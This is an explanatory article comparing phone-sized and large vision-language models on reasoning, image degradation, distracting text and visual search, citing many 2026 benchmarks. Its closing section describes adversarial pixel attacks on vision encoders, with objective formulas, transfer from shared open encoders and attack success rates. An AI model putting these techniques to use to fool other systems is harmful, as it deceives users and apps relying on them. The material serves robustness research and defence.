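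Scores from different sources are hard to compare. On MMMU-Pro, Google reports 73.8 percent for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active. *WeMM-Ecom* (2026), a report on a model for WeChat's online shops, gives the same model 47.3 percent with thinking and 56.1 percent without. The 26.5-point gap between Google's score and the score with thinking is larger than most of the gaps between small and large models in the table, so the safest comparisons are between rows from the same source.

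### How errors compound

If a model gets each of the four steps in the circles problem right 95 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all four right 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). At 85 percent per step, that falls to 52 percent. A 10-point difference per step becomes a 29-point difference over four steps, not far from the gap between Gemma 4 E2B and 31B.

The gap shrinks again on very long problems, where both models almost always fail. *TriViewBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern on questions about several views of the same structure, at four levels of complexity. In one category, the 32B model's lead over Qwen3-VL-2B shrank from about 20 points at the easiest level (85.7 versus 65.6 percent) to about 5 at the hardest (29.7 versus 24.8 percent).

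In practice, a single cause can spoil several steps, so the steps are not independent. Suppose half of an app's photos are sharp and half are poor, and a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time on the sharp ones and 71 percent on the poor ones. The average per step is still 85 percent, but the model now gets all four steps right on 61 percent of the photos, because its errors cluster in the poor ones. Some errors also leave the final answer correct. A bar misread as 41 instead of 40 may still be the tallest, and a model choosing from a list of options can guess correctly after faulty reasoning.

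Self-correction changes the sum too. Say a model gets a step right with probability *p*, repairs a share *c* of its wrong steps, and spoils a share *s* of its correct steps by changing its mind. Its accuracy per step becomes

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

With *p* = 0.85 and *c* = 0.5, a model that never spoils a correct step reaches 92.5 percent accuracy per step and 73 percent over four steps. If it spoils 5 percent of its correct steps, its four-step accuracy falls to 61 percent, and at about 9 percent, checking no longer improves accuracy. A model that starts at 95 percent per step has fewer errors to repair, so checking stops helping it at a spoil rate below 3 percent. Checking is therefore most useful on hard steps and can easily do harm on easy ones.

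Small errors accumulate when a model copies out a diagram. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemma 4 E4B scored about 0.8 out of 1 on individual connections and cells, using a measure that penalises both missing and invented ones. But only 2 to 3 percent of its copies were entirely correct, so any question that depends on the whole diagram almost always starts from a faulty copy.

### Does longer reasoning close the gap?

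Alibaba released each Qwen3-VL model in a thinking version and an instruct version, which normally answers with little or no written reasoning. This table shows the thinking version's score minus the instruct version's, in percentage points, calculated from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*.

| Test | What it asks | 2B | 4B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | mathematics with images | +12.3 | +5.8 | +2.1 |
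| MATH-Vision | competition problems | +14.3 | +8.4 | +6.8 |
| CharXiv reasoning | combining facts in a chart | +10.3 | +10.6 | +2.4 |
| MUIRBench | questions about several images | +20.7 | +11.2 | +7.5 |
| VisualPuzzles | logic puzzles | +3.1 | +5.2 | +1.5 |
| RefSpatialBench | pointing to a described place | −1.4 | −1.3 | +5.8 |
| OCRBench | reading text | −6.6 | −7.3 | −4.0 |
| ScreenSpot Pro | finding a control on a screen | −16.3 | −10.3 | −0.8 |

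Longer reasoning narrows the gap on the first five tests but doesn't close it. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, the 4B model is 23 points behind the 32B model when neither uses longer reasoning and 15 points behind when both do. On MathVista, the 2B thinking model (73.6 percent) scores about the same as the 4B instruct model (73.7), but on MMMU-Pro it is more than 10 points behind.

For the small models, thinking lowers scores on the last three tests, which mostly require looking at the image. One plausible reason is that the written reasoning drifts from the image. Each new word depends on both the image and everything the model has written so far, so if the model misreads a digit in the first line, it may still treat that digit as correct in the tenth. However, the two versions were also trained differently, and the report does not test what causes the drop.

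*Seeing vs. Counting* gives clearer evidence that the image is the bottleneck, because it varied only how long the model could think. When Gemma 4 E4B worked from diagrams, its accuracy was 6.5 percent with a limit of 512 thinking tokens, 8.7 percent with 8,192 and 8.0 percent with no limit. When it received the same content as text, accuracy rose from 14.0 to 25.3 and then 25.6 percent. Longer thinking therefore helped the model reason about text but hardly helped when it had to extract the facts from a diagram. The larger models gained even more with text. The 31B model's accuracy rose from 27.7 percent with 512 tokens to 47.1 percent with no limit.

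Thinking also does little for small models on some spatial questions. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma 4 E4B scored 51.0 percent when it answered directly and 53.8 percent (±1.9) with thinking. Its precision and recall when answering directly match what a model would get by giving the same answer to every two-way question. Larger models don't reliably benefit from thinking either. The 26B-A4B model gained about 7 points, and the 31B model lost almost 9.

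### What thinking costs on a phone

At the Galaxy S26 Ultra's 20 tokens a second, 512 tokens of thinking take 26 seconds, and 8,192 take nearly seven minutes. In the tests on diagrams, the extra thinking raised E4B's accuracy by only about 2 points when it worked from the image. Qwen's sample code for Qwen3.5-4B allows up to 81,920 tokens, which would take more than an hour at that speed, although most answers would be far shorter. In the model card, Qwen also advises leaving room for at least 128,000 tokens of text and images to preserve the model's thinking ability. On a phone, the KV cache for that many tokens would compete for memory with the model itself.

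The effect on the battery is easier to estimate than to find in published measurements. If a phone draws 5 watts while it generates text and has a 19 watt-hour battery, 8,192 tokens use about 3 percent of the charge, and a ten-token direct answer uses almost nothing. Thirty 8,192-token responses would nearly empty the battery. The actual drain depends on the chip and on how hot the phone gets.

A low limit on thinking can make a model run out of tokens before it answers. In *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026), a 4B model reached the limit on 223 of 900 questions from MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, and scored 58.3 percent. With a much higher limit, it ran out on only two questions and scored 74.2 percent. The second test also changed the image handling, the prompt format and how the model picks its words, so the higher limit may account for only part of the gain. An app that limits thinking should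 count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, since they need different fixes.

### Irrelevant images and text

A photo of a receipt may also show a menu, and an app may add text to the user's question, such as an earlier message. *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how such additions affect a model's answers by adding irrelevant images or misleading text to school science questions, producing 8,100 altered examples. One example puts the sentence "The Earth is actually flat" before a question about whether an object is shiny or scratchy.

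Distracting text usually lowered scores more than distracting images did. Adding a distracting hint to questions that had none lowered InternVL2-2B's score by 9.1 points and the 8B version's by 1.2. An unrelated image lowered their scores by 4.6 and 1.0 points. In Qwen2-VL, however, the larger model lost more, with the same distracting hints lowering the 2B version's score by 6.4 points and the 7B version's by 7.7.

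Models trained to reason at length were not much more resistant to the added hints. Two 7B reasoning models, VL-Rethinker and MM-Eureka, lost 5.8 and 6.7 points, about as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary model of the same size, which lost 7.0. VL-Rethinker was harmed most by hints that contradicted the facts and not at all by non sequiturs. When a hint turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model's written reasoning changed more than when the answer stayed right. This suggests that the model had used the false statement in its reasoning, although a comparison of wording can't prove it.

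With an unrelated image present, the smallest Qwen2-VL model's score rose from 63.3 to 73.8 percent when it was told to ignore irrelevant information. The image had not lowered the score, so the instruction seems to have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model attend more closely to the question. The same instruction slightly lowered the 7B model's score.

Most of these models are from 2024 and early 2025, and some, including InternVL2, had trained on the original science questions, which may have inflated their scores. The pattern also changed with the type of image. On everyday photos, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 67.2 to 62.1 percent with extra text and to 57.0 percent with an unrelated image. In a phone app, clutter in the image could therefore matter as much as extra text in the prompt.

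### What small models do well and where they fail

Phone-sized models now read clear text well. On DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, the instruct version of Qwen3-VL-2B scores 93.3 percent and the 235B version scores 97.1 percent. Small models are also fairly good at finding a single fact in a chart, but they are worse at reasoning about it. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-4B answers 83.9 percent of CharXiv's descriptive questions correctly but only 50.3 percent of its reasoning questions.

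A model on a phone may be able to read the name on a monument but not know who built it, because that fact isn't in the picture. On SimpleVQA, which tests factual knowledge about what an image shows, Qwen3.5-4B scores 43.4 percent and the 9B version scores 51.2 percent.

Small models seem to count reliably on one test but not on others. Qwen3.5-4B scores 96.3 percent on CountBench, where each photo contains two to ten of the objects to be counted. In Liquid AI's tests with thinking turned off, it scored 86.7 percent on a version of the same benchmark, and Gemma 4 E2B scored 70.4 percent. A model that reliably counts five apples may still miscount the connections in a wiring diagram, as E4B's faulty copies show.

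Model size still matters a great deal for understanding spatial relations. On RefSpatialBench, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-4B scores 45.3 percent and the 32B version scores 67.2 percent. An app that tells a user which of two shelves holds the right box depends more on understanding spatial relations than on reading.

Comparing several images is also hard for the smallest models, though thinking helps. On MUIRBench, Qwen3-VL-2B scores 47.4 percent as an instruct model and 68.1 percent with thinking. In Liquid AI's direct-answer tests, Gemma 4 E2B scored 32.9 percent and LFM2.5-VL-3B scored 58.3 percent. Liquid AI's previous 3B model, which was nearly the same size, had scored 34.9 percent. The 23-point gain came partly from better training for questions about several images.

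### Are the gains just practice?

Developers know which skills the popular benchmarks test and can train for them without using the test questions. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning on about 30,000 problems, including mathematics and visual puzzles. Alibaba also added tasks for counting objects in unexpected arrangements and for reading clocks, because the models tended to answer from habit. This is reasonable engineering, but a rising score may reflect practice on a type of question more than a general improvement in visual reasoning.

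Qwen's own figures give the objection some support. On VLMs Are Blind, which asks simple questions about shapes, such as how often two lines cross, Qwen3.5-4B scores 92.6 percent and the older Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scores 72.5 percent. On BabyVision, which tests basic visual skills that young children have, they score 19.1 and 18.6 percent. If the newer model simply saw better, it should have a clear lead on both tests. Qwen3.5-9B scores 25.8 percent on BabyVision under the same conditions, so the test is not too hard to show a difference.

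Practice on similar problems can't easily explain the gaps between small and large models in the same family, however. The small and large Qwen3-VL models presumably trained on similar problems, and the small ones also learned from the outputs of larger models, yet they remain far behind on charts and competition problems. In Endo and Yeung-Levy's experiment, every model trained on every task in the test, and the smaller ones still did worse. The objection therefore applies mainly to claims that a new phone-sized model has caught up with an older large one. A developer can check such a claim using photos taken and questions written after the model's release.

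## Blurred, resized, rotated and unfamiliar images

Most of the scores above come from sharp, upright benchmark images, but phone users often send worse ones. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SnapBench*, ran automatic checks on 5,000 photos that people had uploaded with a question to a Tencent search service, and the checks flagged 58 percent for problems such as blur, poor light or heavy compression.

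In tests so far, small models mostly haven't lost more accuracy on such photos than larger ones, even though they perceive less to begin with. The loss depends more on the model's family and the kind of damage than on the model's size. However, the evidence is thinnest for models below 4 billion parameters, which include many phone models.

### One set of questions, 133 settings

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on benchmark images altered in 49 ways. Seven of the alterations, such as turning the image upside down, are either on or off, and the other 42 come in three strengths, which makes 133 settings in total. None of them is an adversarial perturbation. This study is separate from Saxena and Suglia's comparison of 19 models.

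Saxena and colleagues tested the models on 869 questions from MMBench, which covers everyday perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro. Two of the eleven models were thinking versions of Qwen3-VL. The other nine answered immediately, and the results below are for those nine unless stated otherwise.

An accuracy drop is hard to interpret if the model hardly needed the image. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide the drop by the visual gain, and call the result the relative corruption error:

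relative corruption error = accuracy drop / visual gain × 100%

If a model scores 80 percent with the image and 50 percent without it, its visual gain is 30 points. If blur then lowers its score to 68 percent, the drop is 12 points and the relative corruption error is 40 percent, meaning that blur has removed 40 percent of the benefit of having the image. At a relative corruption error of 100 percent, the model does no better than it would without the image.

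The measure matters here because the average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A 5-point drop therefore removes about 11 percent of the image's benefit on MMBench, but 42 percent on MMMU-Pro.

### Which changes do the damage

Most mild changes barely affected accuracy. On MMBench, 304 of the 378 combinations of a model and a mild change lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The table gives average accuracy drops on MMBench, in percentage points, for three sizes of Qwen3-VL and three of InternVL3.5. It includes some of the exceptions, along with JPEG compression, which was harmless even when strong.

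| Change | What it does | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, strong | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | scales the image up | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | warps the image like a sheet of rubber | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | smears the image outwards from the centre | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Solarizing | inverts the brighter tones | 5.5 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
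| Pixelation | replaces detail with coarse blocks | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | adds grain, as in a dark photo | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | imitates frosted glass | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | discards fine detail to save space | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Mild glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points across all nine models, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Elsewhere the paper gives a 4.0-point drop from darkening for the Qwen3-VL models, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.6 but is still smaller than their drop from mild glass blur. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

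Glass blur even did less harm as it got stronger. The effect smooths the image and swaps nearby pixels, but the published settings list only the amount of smoothing as changing with strength. If the swapping causes the harm and stays the same, stronger smoothing would partly hide it, and the "mild" setting may not have been the easiest one for a model.

The largest drops, 26 to 34 points, came from enlarging the image to six times its size. Saxena and colleagues attribute them to artefacts of interpolation, which fills in the new pixels. We find this puzzling, because enlarging an image loses no information, while shrinking it to 15 percent of its size loses a great deal and lowered Qwen3-VL's score by only 4.9 points. The listed settings give only the scale factor. If the software also cropped the enlarged image back to its original dimensions, the model received about 3 percent of the scene,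 and the drop would have little to do with interpolation. Until someone checks the code, we wouldn't treat 34 points as the effect of ordinary resizing.

Strong elastic distortion lowered every model's score by 23 to 29 points, while mild distortion had very little effect. Few phone photos are as warped as the strongly distorted images, although a crumpled receipt or the label on a soft packet comes close.

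Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. These drops overstate the models' errors, because the questions and the answers counted as correct stayed the same. Mirroring moves a cup from the left to the right, for example, but a model that answers "on the right" is marked wrong. A model that correctly identifies a colour-inverted red car as cyan is also marked wrong.

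Small rotations did little harm. On MMBench, a 5-degree tilt was never among the five mild changes that hurt a model most, so it lowered scores by at most 2.8 points in any model and at most 1.2 in Qwen3-VL-4B. Even a 30-degree rotation was not among the five most harmful strong changes for any model. But MMBench questions are mostly about scenes and objects, and rotation could do more harm when the image is a receipt full of small print.

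### Why moving pixels might hurt more than darkening them

Saxena and colleagues call the models "semantically strong but spatially fragile", and suspect that the vision encoder is the cause. In training, the encoder learned which patterns usually appear inside each small square of an image. Darkening changes all the pixels in a square together, so the edge of a printed digit stays where it was. Glass blur breaks the edge up, and elastic distortion bends it or pushes it into the next square. After either of these changes, the vectors the encoder computes may no longer match anything it learned.

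Saxena and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis, which they could have done by comparing encoders with different square sizes. Familiarity could explain much of the same pattern. Photos on the web come in every brightness, and most are JPEG files, so training data includes many dim and compressed images but few that are warped or upside down. Strong JPEG compression is a useful case because it alters the detail inside every square, yet it lowered the score by less than one point.

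Saxena and colleagues recommend adding resampled, warped and flipped images to the training data, which should help under either explanation. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that damages the visual tokens instead of the image. It hides some tokens, adds noise to others, and trains the language backbone to recover the encoder's clean vectors at one of the backbone's middle layers. The paper reports higher accuracy on images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. The method needs extra components only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before, which makes the method attractive for phones.

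### Comparing small and large models

The table shows each model's accuracy in percent on clean images and in its worst setting. The last column gives the relative corruption error in the worst MMMU-Pro setting. The worst-setting and no-image scores are calculated from the drops and visual gains that Saxena and colleagues report.

| Model | MMBench, clean | MMBench, worst | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, worst | MMMU-Pro, no image | Relative corruption error |
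|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 62.1 | 31.5 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 104% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 60.0 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 23.8 | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 61.3 | 40.7 | 26.2 | 23.7 | 85% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 55.8 | 37.3 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 57.4 | 41.0 | 28.7 | 26.8 | 87% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 57.2 | 42.0 | 32.4 | 26.9 | 64% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 55.4 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 19.8 | 47% |
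| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 54.5 | 31.2 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3 | 53.2 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 92% |

On MMBench, model size made little difference. In its worst setting, Qwen3-VL-4B scored slightly higher than both larger Qwen3-VL models. Averaged over all 133 settings, it lost about 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the 8B model and 1.7 for the 30B model. The InternVL3.5 models lost slightly less as size increased (3.5, 3.3 and 2.7 points), but even the largest lost more than Qwen3-VL-4B.

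The same is true of mild glass blur, which is closer to what a phone user might encounter. It lowered the scores of the three Qwen3-VL models by 7.0, 8.3 and 5.6 points, and those of the three InternVL3.5 models by 10.8, 9.6 and 9.5. With 869 questions, each of these drops has a margin of error of 2 points or more, so most of the differences within a family could be chance, though the differences between the families are less likely to be.

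In the worst setting on MMMU-Pro, image damage wiped out all of Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain (its improvement over answering with no image) and 85 percent of Qwen3-VL-30B's. The 4B model scored 24.4 percent with no image, 31.5 percent with an undamaged image and 24.1 percent with a damaged one. Its drop of 7.4 points exceeded its visual gain of 7.1 points, for a relative corruption error (the drop divided by the gain) of 104 percent. The 30B model lost more points, falling 14.5 from 40.7 to 26.2 percent (another table in the paper gives a drop of 13.9), but its visual gain was 17.0 points.

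The 4B model's accuracy dropped less than the 30B model's because it had relied less on the image. Ranking the two by accuracy drop alone would make the 4B model seem more robust, even though the 30B model scored higher on both clean and damaged images.

These figures come from a small sample. If 15 percent of the 4B model's answers turned wrong and 7.6 percent turned right, the margin of error on its drop would be about 4 points with 532 questions. The sample may be even smaller, because no number of correct answers out of 532 rounds to 31.5, 40.7 or 42.0 percent, while all nine clean scores are possible with 324 questions. That would raise the margin to about 5 points. If the 30B model's drop is as uncertain, the 7-point difference between the two drops is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. Choosing the worst of 133 settings also exaggerates both drops.

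The 104 percent figure is therefore much less precise than it looks. The 4B model's scores with the damaged image and with no image differ by 0.3 points, which is one or two questions. It's fair to say the damaged image was about as bad as no image, but the difference is too small to establish that it was worse.

Longer reasoning didn't keep Qwen3-VL-4B accurate on degraded images. Its thinking version scored 43.5 percent on clean MMMU-Pro images, 12 points more than the version that answered immediately. In its worst setting, the thinking version fell 19.1 points to 24.4 percent, the same score the immediate-answer version got without an image. The 8B thinking model fell from 50.0 to 26.9 percent. A model on a phone could therefore spend minutes reasoning about a badly damaged photo without improving its answer.

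The comparison is limited as evidence about phones for two reasons. First, Qwen3-VL-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 3 billion parameters for each token, so it doesn't test the effect of more computation. Second, all the models have at least 4 billion parameters, and Endo and Yeung-Levy found that perception gets worse as backbones shrink below that size. A 2B model may therefore fail on damaged images that a 4B model can handle.

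### Searching with a phone photo

Chen and colleagues compare models with as few as 2 billion parameters, although these models search instead of answering. For example, a user photographs a flower and asks "What kind of plant is this?", and the model must find the matching item among 9,085 captioned images, including many near misses such as other flowers. The model turns the photo and question into a vector and ranks the items by how close their vectors are to it. Many of the 16 models tested are vision-language models that their developers adapted for search.

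The test has 1,145 searches. Chen and colleagues damaged the photos in 15 ways, each at three strengths, and the questions in 8 ways, for a total of 53 conditions. They kept the gallery and the correct answers fixed, so any change in the score comes from the damage.

Three families include both a 2B model and a 7B or 8B one. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the first result was correct when each kind of damage was at its strongest. "Degraded" photos are dark, overexposed, blurred, compressed or low in resolution. "Removed" means heavy cropping or shrinking. "Turned" covers rotation, perspective and lens distortion, and "covered" refers to watermarks, scribbles, mosaics and interface elements.

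| Model | Clean | Degraded | Removed | Turned | Covered | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GME-2B | 61.8 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 6.1 |
| GME-7B | 68.0 | 58.5 | 54.1 | 63.6 | 59.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 64.6 | 53.4 | 42.3 | 61.1 | 55.4 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 65.5 | 55.7 | 46.8 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 9.7 |
| Ops-MM-2B | 77.6 | 57.7 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 11.2 |
| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1 | 58.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 67.4 | 11.3 |

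The larger model in each family scores higher in every column, usually by only a few points, but its score doesn't reliably drop less on degraded images. GME-7B dropped more than GME-2B, the larger Qwen model dropped less than the smaller one, and the two Ops-MM models dropped about the same. Model family matters far more than size. On heavily cropped or shrunken photos, Ops-MM-2B beat the 8B Qwen model by 21 points.

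Rotating photos by up to 180 degrees is among the milder kinds of damage here, and it lowered the 16 models' scores by only 5.2 points on average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that models are spatially fragile, because turning a photo of a tulip doesn't change which item is correct, whereas turning an MMBench image can change the right answer. Rotation also leaves the detail inside the flower intact, unlike glass blur or elastic distortion, and scrambled or missing detail seems to hurt the models more than an unusual angle does.

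Averaged over all models and kinds of damage, mild damage lowered scores by 0.8 points, medium damage by 3.8 and strong damage by 11.2. Poor focus, low light, cropping and watermarks had almost no effect until the strongest level, where scores collapsed. A developer who tested only moderately dark photos could miss the problem.

Chen and colleagues damaged the images with software, so they also tested the models on 200 real uploads. Cropped or shrunken photos and degraded ones again lowered accuracy the most, by 12.4 and 9.8 points respectively. Models that did well on the artificially damaged images also tended to do well on the real photos (a rank correlation of 0.83). But a real blurred photo has no sharp version to compare it with, so these drops are less certain than those in the controlled test.

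Some of the paper's numbers don't agree, so gaps of a few points call for caution. Ops-MM-7B scores 79.1 percent on clean photos in the main results but 69.6 percent in the same mode in an appendix. The results for damage to both the photo and the question are also strange. A compressed photo or a typo alone barely affected GME-2B, but the two together lowered its score by 48 points. VLM2Vec, another family of search models, improved when both inputs were damaged. These results seem to us as likely to come from a difference in how inputs were prepared for the combined test as from a real effect.

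In a visual search app, adding the user's question to the photo can reduce accuracy more than using a small model does. The 16 models were 11.2 points more accurate on average when they matched the photo alone against the gallery images than when they used text as well. Chen and colleagues explain that "What flower is this?" fits every flower in the gallery, so it raises the scores of the wrong ones too. On GME-7B, replacing the question with the name of the object cut the loss from 7.7 points to 0.2, but that isn't a fair test of their explanation because the name gives away the answer. Whether or not they are right, an app that identifies objects could try searching with the photo alone.

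### A 3B model that stops answering

Blur can cause problems besides lower accuracy. *PhoneQC* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photos that people had submitted to trade in their phones. Each model uses up to three images of a phone to fill in a form covering the phone's model, storage, battery, lock status and defects, and receives a score out of 100. It can also decline or pass the order to a human.

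On 335 ordinary orders, Qwen2.5-VL-3B filled in the form 98 percent of the time and scored 26.6. In a separate test on 80 orders, it filled in only 35 percent of the blurred ones and scored 23.3 on those. With an unreadable screenshot it filled in 50 percent. (All the percentages in this test are multiples of five, so each condition may have covered only 20 orders.)

Declining to judge a blurred photo can be the right decision. Deng and colleagues then trained the same model on how staff had filled in other forms, and this version completed every blurred order. It scored 25.9, hardly better than before, so the training apparently made it answer more often without making it much better at interpreting blurred photos.

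Both scores are low. A form filled in with the most common answers, regardless of the photos, scores 28.1 on the 335 orders, more than the untrained 3B model. Reporting only the small drop under blur would hide that the model was barely useful on sharp photos. Deng and colleagues compare the 3B model under blur only with its trained version, so their results don't show whether a larger model would have kept answering.

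### Unusual viewpoints and altered objects

A sharp, upright photo can still be unlike anything in the training data. One well-studied kind is the natural adversarial photo, an unedited picture that people find easy and models get wrong. A benchmark called NaturalBench pairs each question with two such photos that need different answers, so a model that ignores the image gets at least one of them wrong. Parikh and colleagues report that their training method clearly improves results on NaturalBench. They compared training methods rather than model sizes, but the result suggests that a phone model could get better at these photos without getting larger.

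The closest evidence on how model size affects recognition from unusual viewpoints is the "turned" column in the search results. The drops for the small and large models were 3.0 and 4.4 points in GME, 3.5 and 3.2 in Qwen3-VL-Embedding, and 4.3 for both sizes of Ops-MM. A small model was no worse at recognising a rotated or skewed object. But software that skews a photo can't show the underside of a chair or the back of a kettle, and a model needs to have learned what those look like. ObjectNet, a set of photos of objects from varied viewpoints and against different backgrounds, would be a better test.

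Altering a familiar object can cause a different kind of error. If a picture shows a dog with five legs, a model asked how many legs the dog has may answer "four" because dogs normally have four. Alibaba's extra counting tasks for Qwen3-VL were aimed at such errors.

It isn't obvious whether a small or a large model should do worse on these images. A smaller backbone extracts less from the image, so it is more likely to miss the fifth leg. A larger one has usually learned more about the world, and its stronger priors could override the evidence in the image. Neither Saxena and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included images of this kind, so their finding that size matters little doesn't settle the question.

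The colour inversion results don't show whether a model is looking at the image or answering from habit, because of how the test scores answers. A tomato with inverted colours is a familiar object with an altered feature, but if the question is about its colour, the expected answer is still "red". The test therefore marks a model wrong if it looks carefully and answers "cyan", and right if it answers "red" from habit. To tell these apart, a tester would have to write new correct answers for the altered images and count how often the model gives the old ones.

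Cracked phones are a more everyday example of an altered object, and the trade-in results allow a rough comparison between a small model and a server model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score fell from 33.5 on phones in mint condition to 20.0 on phones listed with an inner crack. The score of Step-1o, a closed model that runs on a server, fell by a similar amount, from 37.9 to 23.3 on the orders it agreed to answer. Part of each drop may come from the form, since a damaged phone has more defects to report. The 3B model's score on phones with inner cracks is also based on only 19 answered orders.

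## Images altered to deceive: pixel perturbations and misleading text

Camera shake damages a photo at random, but an attacker can try thousands of changes and keep whichever one fools the model. The attacker can shift the pixels slightly (an adversarial perturbation) or put misleading words in the picture (a typographic attack). Larger models are not reliably better at resisting pixel changes, and one attack fooled them more often than smaller ones. The largest models make far fewer mistakes when a picture contains misleading words, but this improvement appears only in models much too large to run on a phone.

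### What a pixel attack looks for

An image file stores three colour values for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. An attacker sets a limit, ε, on how much each value can change. With a limit of 8/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, a change few people would notice in a photo.

The language backbone never receives the pixels, only the vectors that the vision encoder computes from them, so an attacker can fool the whole model by changing the vectors. Let *v*(*x*) be the vectors for the original image *x*, and *δ* the change to its pixels. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer, searches for the *δ* that makes

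‖*v*(*x* + *δ*) − *v*(*x*)‖²

as large as possible without exceeding ε anywhere. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer. It uses another image *t*, which would naturally produce that answer, and makes

‖*v*(*x* + *δ*) − *v*(*t*)‖²

as small as possible. With the jar of hazelnut spread, an untargeted attack would move the encoded photo away from the original in any direction, and a targeted attack would move it towards, say, a jar of strawberry jam.

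In a white-box attack, the attacker has the encoder's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the vectors. In a black-box attack, the attacker either relies on the model's replies or attacks a similar open model and hopes the altered image also fools the target. Both attacks require control of the image file, which an attacker can have over a picture in a message or on a web page but normally not over a photo the user has just taken.

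### One published encoder, many models

The encoder is a small part of most vision-language models. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, put it at 18 percent of the parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.9 percent in the 72B version, which they say uses the same encoder. They attacked only the encoder, which saved a lot of computation. On one server graphics card, they made an altered image for the 3B model in about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

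If a small and a large model use an identical encoder, an image altered to mislead the small model's encoder will produce the same wrong vectors in the large model. The attacker then doesn't need the large model's parameters or hardware that can run it. Zini and colleagues did not test this, and two models that start with the same encoder can end up with different ones after training, as in Endo and Yeung-Levy's experiment.

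The nearest test is in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The researchers computed perturbations on three encoders from CLIP, a widely used open family of models trained to match images with captions, and then showed the altered images to other models. Of 57 images, 38 fooled Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 39 fooled the 7B version and 43 fooled the 72B version. All three were clearly vulnerable to images made without using them, but with so few images, the differences between the sizes could be chance.

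The same images fooled GPT-4o mini 93 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4 32 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues infer that OpenAI's encoder closely resembles the open CLIP ones. Other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

A phone model's vulnerability to altered images may therefore depend more on where its encoder came from than on the model's size. Gemini Nano 4 derives from Gemma 4 models that anyone can download, so an attacker can practise on a closely related model. The altered image might still fail if Google changed the encoder or if the phone resizes the picture first. Apple doesn't release its encoder, but the result on GPT-4o mini suggests that keeping an encoder secret is weak protection on its own.

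### Four small models under attack

Zini and colleagues attacked four open models using 1,000 images from ImageNet. For targeted attacks, they randomly paired each image with another and tried to make the model describe the first as the second. For example, a model might have to describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Each model described the altered image in one sentence. A separate language model then judged whether the description differed from the original image's description for untargeted attacks, or matched the other image's description for targeted attacks.

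The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over four runs. The limits are fractions of the full range of colour values.

| Model | Parameters | Untargeted, limit 0.05 | Targeted, limit 0.05 | Targeted, limit 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 3 billion | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.7 billion | 93.7 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.1 billion | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
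| FastVLM-7B | 7.8 billion | 99.8 | 26.4 | 29.5 |

It was much easier to make a model describe the image wrongly than to make it give a chosen description. On these figures, an attacker is more likely to succeed in making an app miss the nuts on a label than in making it say "strawberry jam".

However, these limits are large compared with the 4/255 or 8/255 that other researchers commonly use. The smallest, 0.05, is about 13/255, and 0.20 is 51/255, a fifth of the full range. Zini and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible, which is plausible for many photos at the smallest limit but doubtful at the largest.

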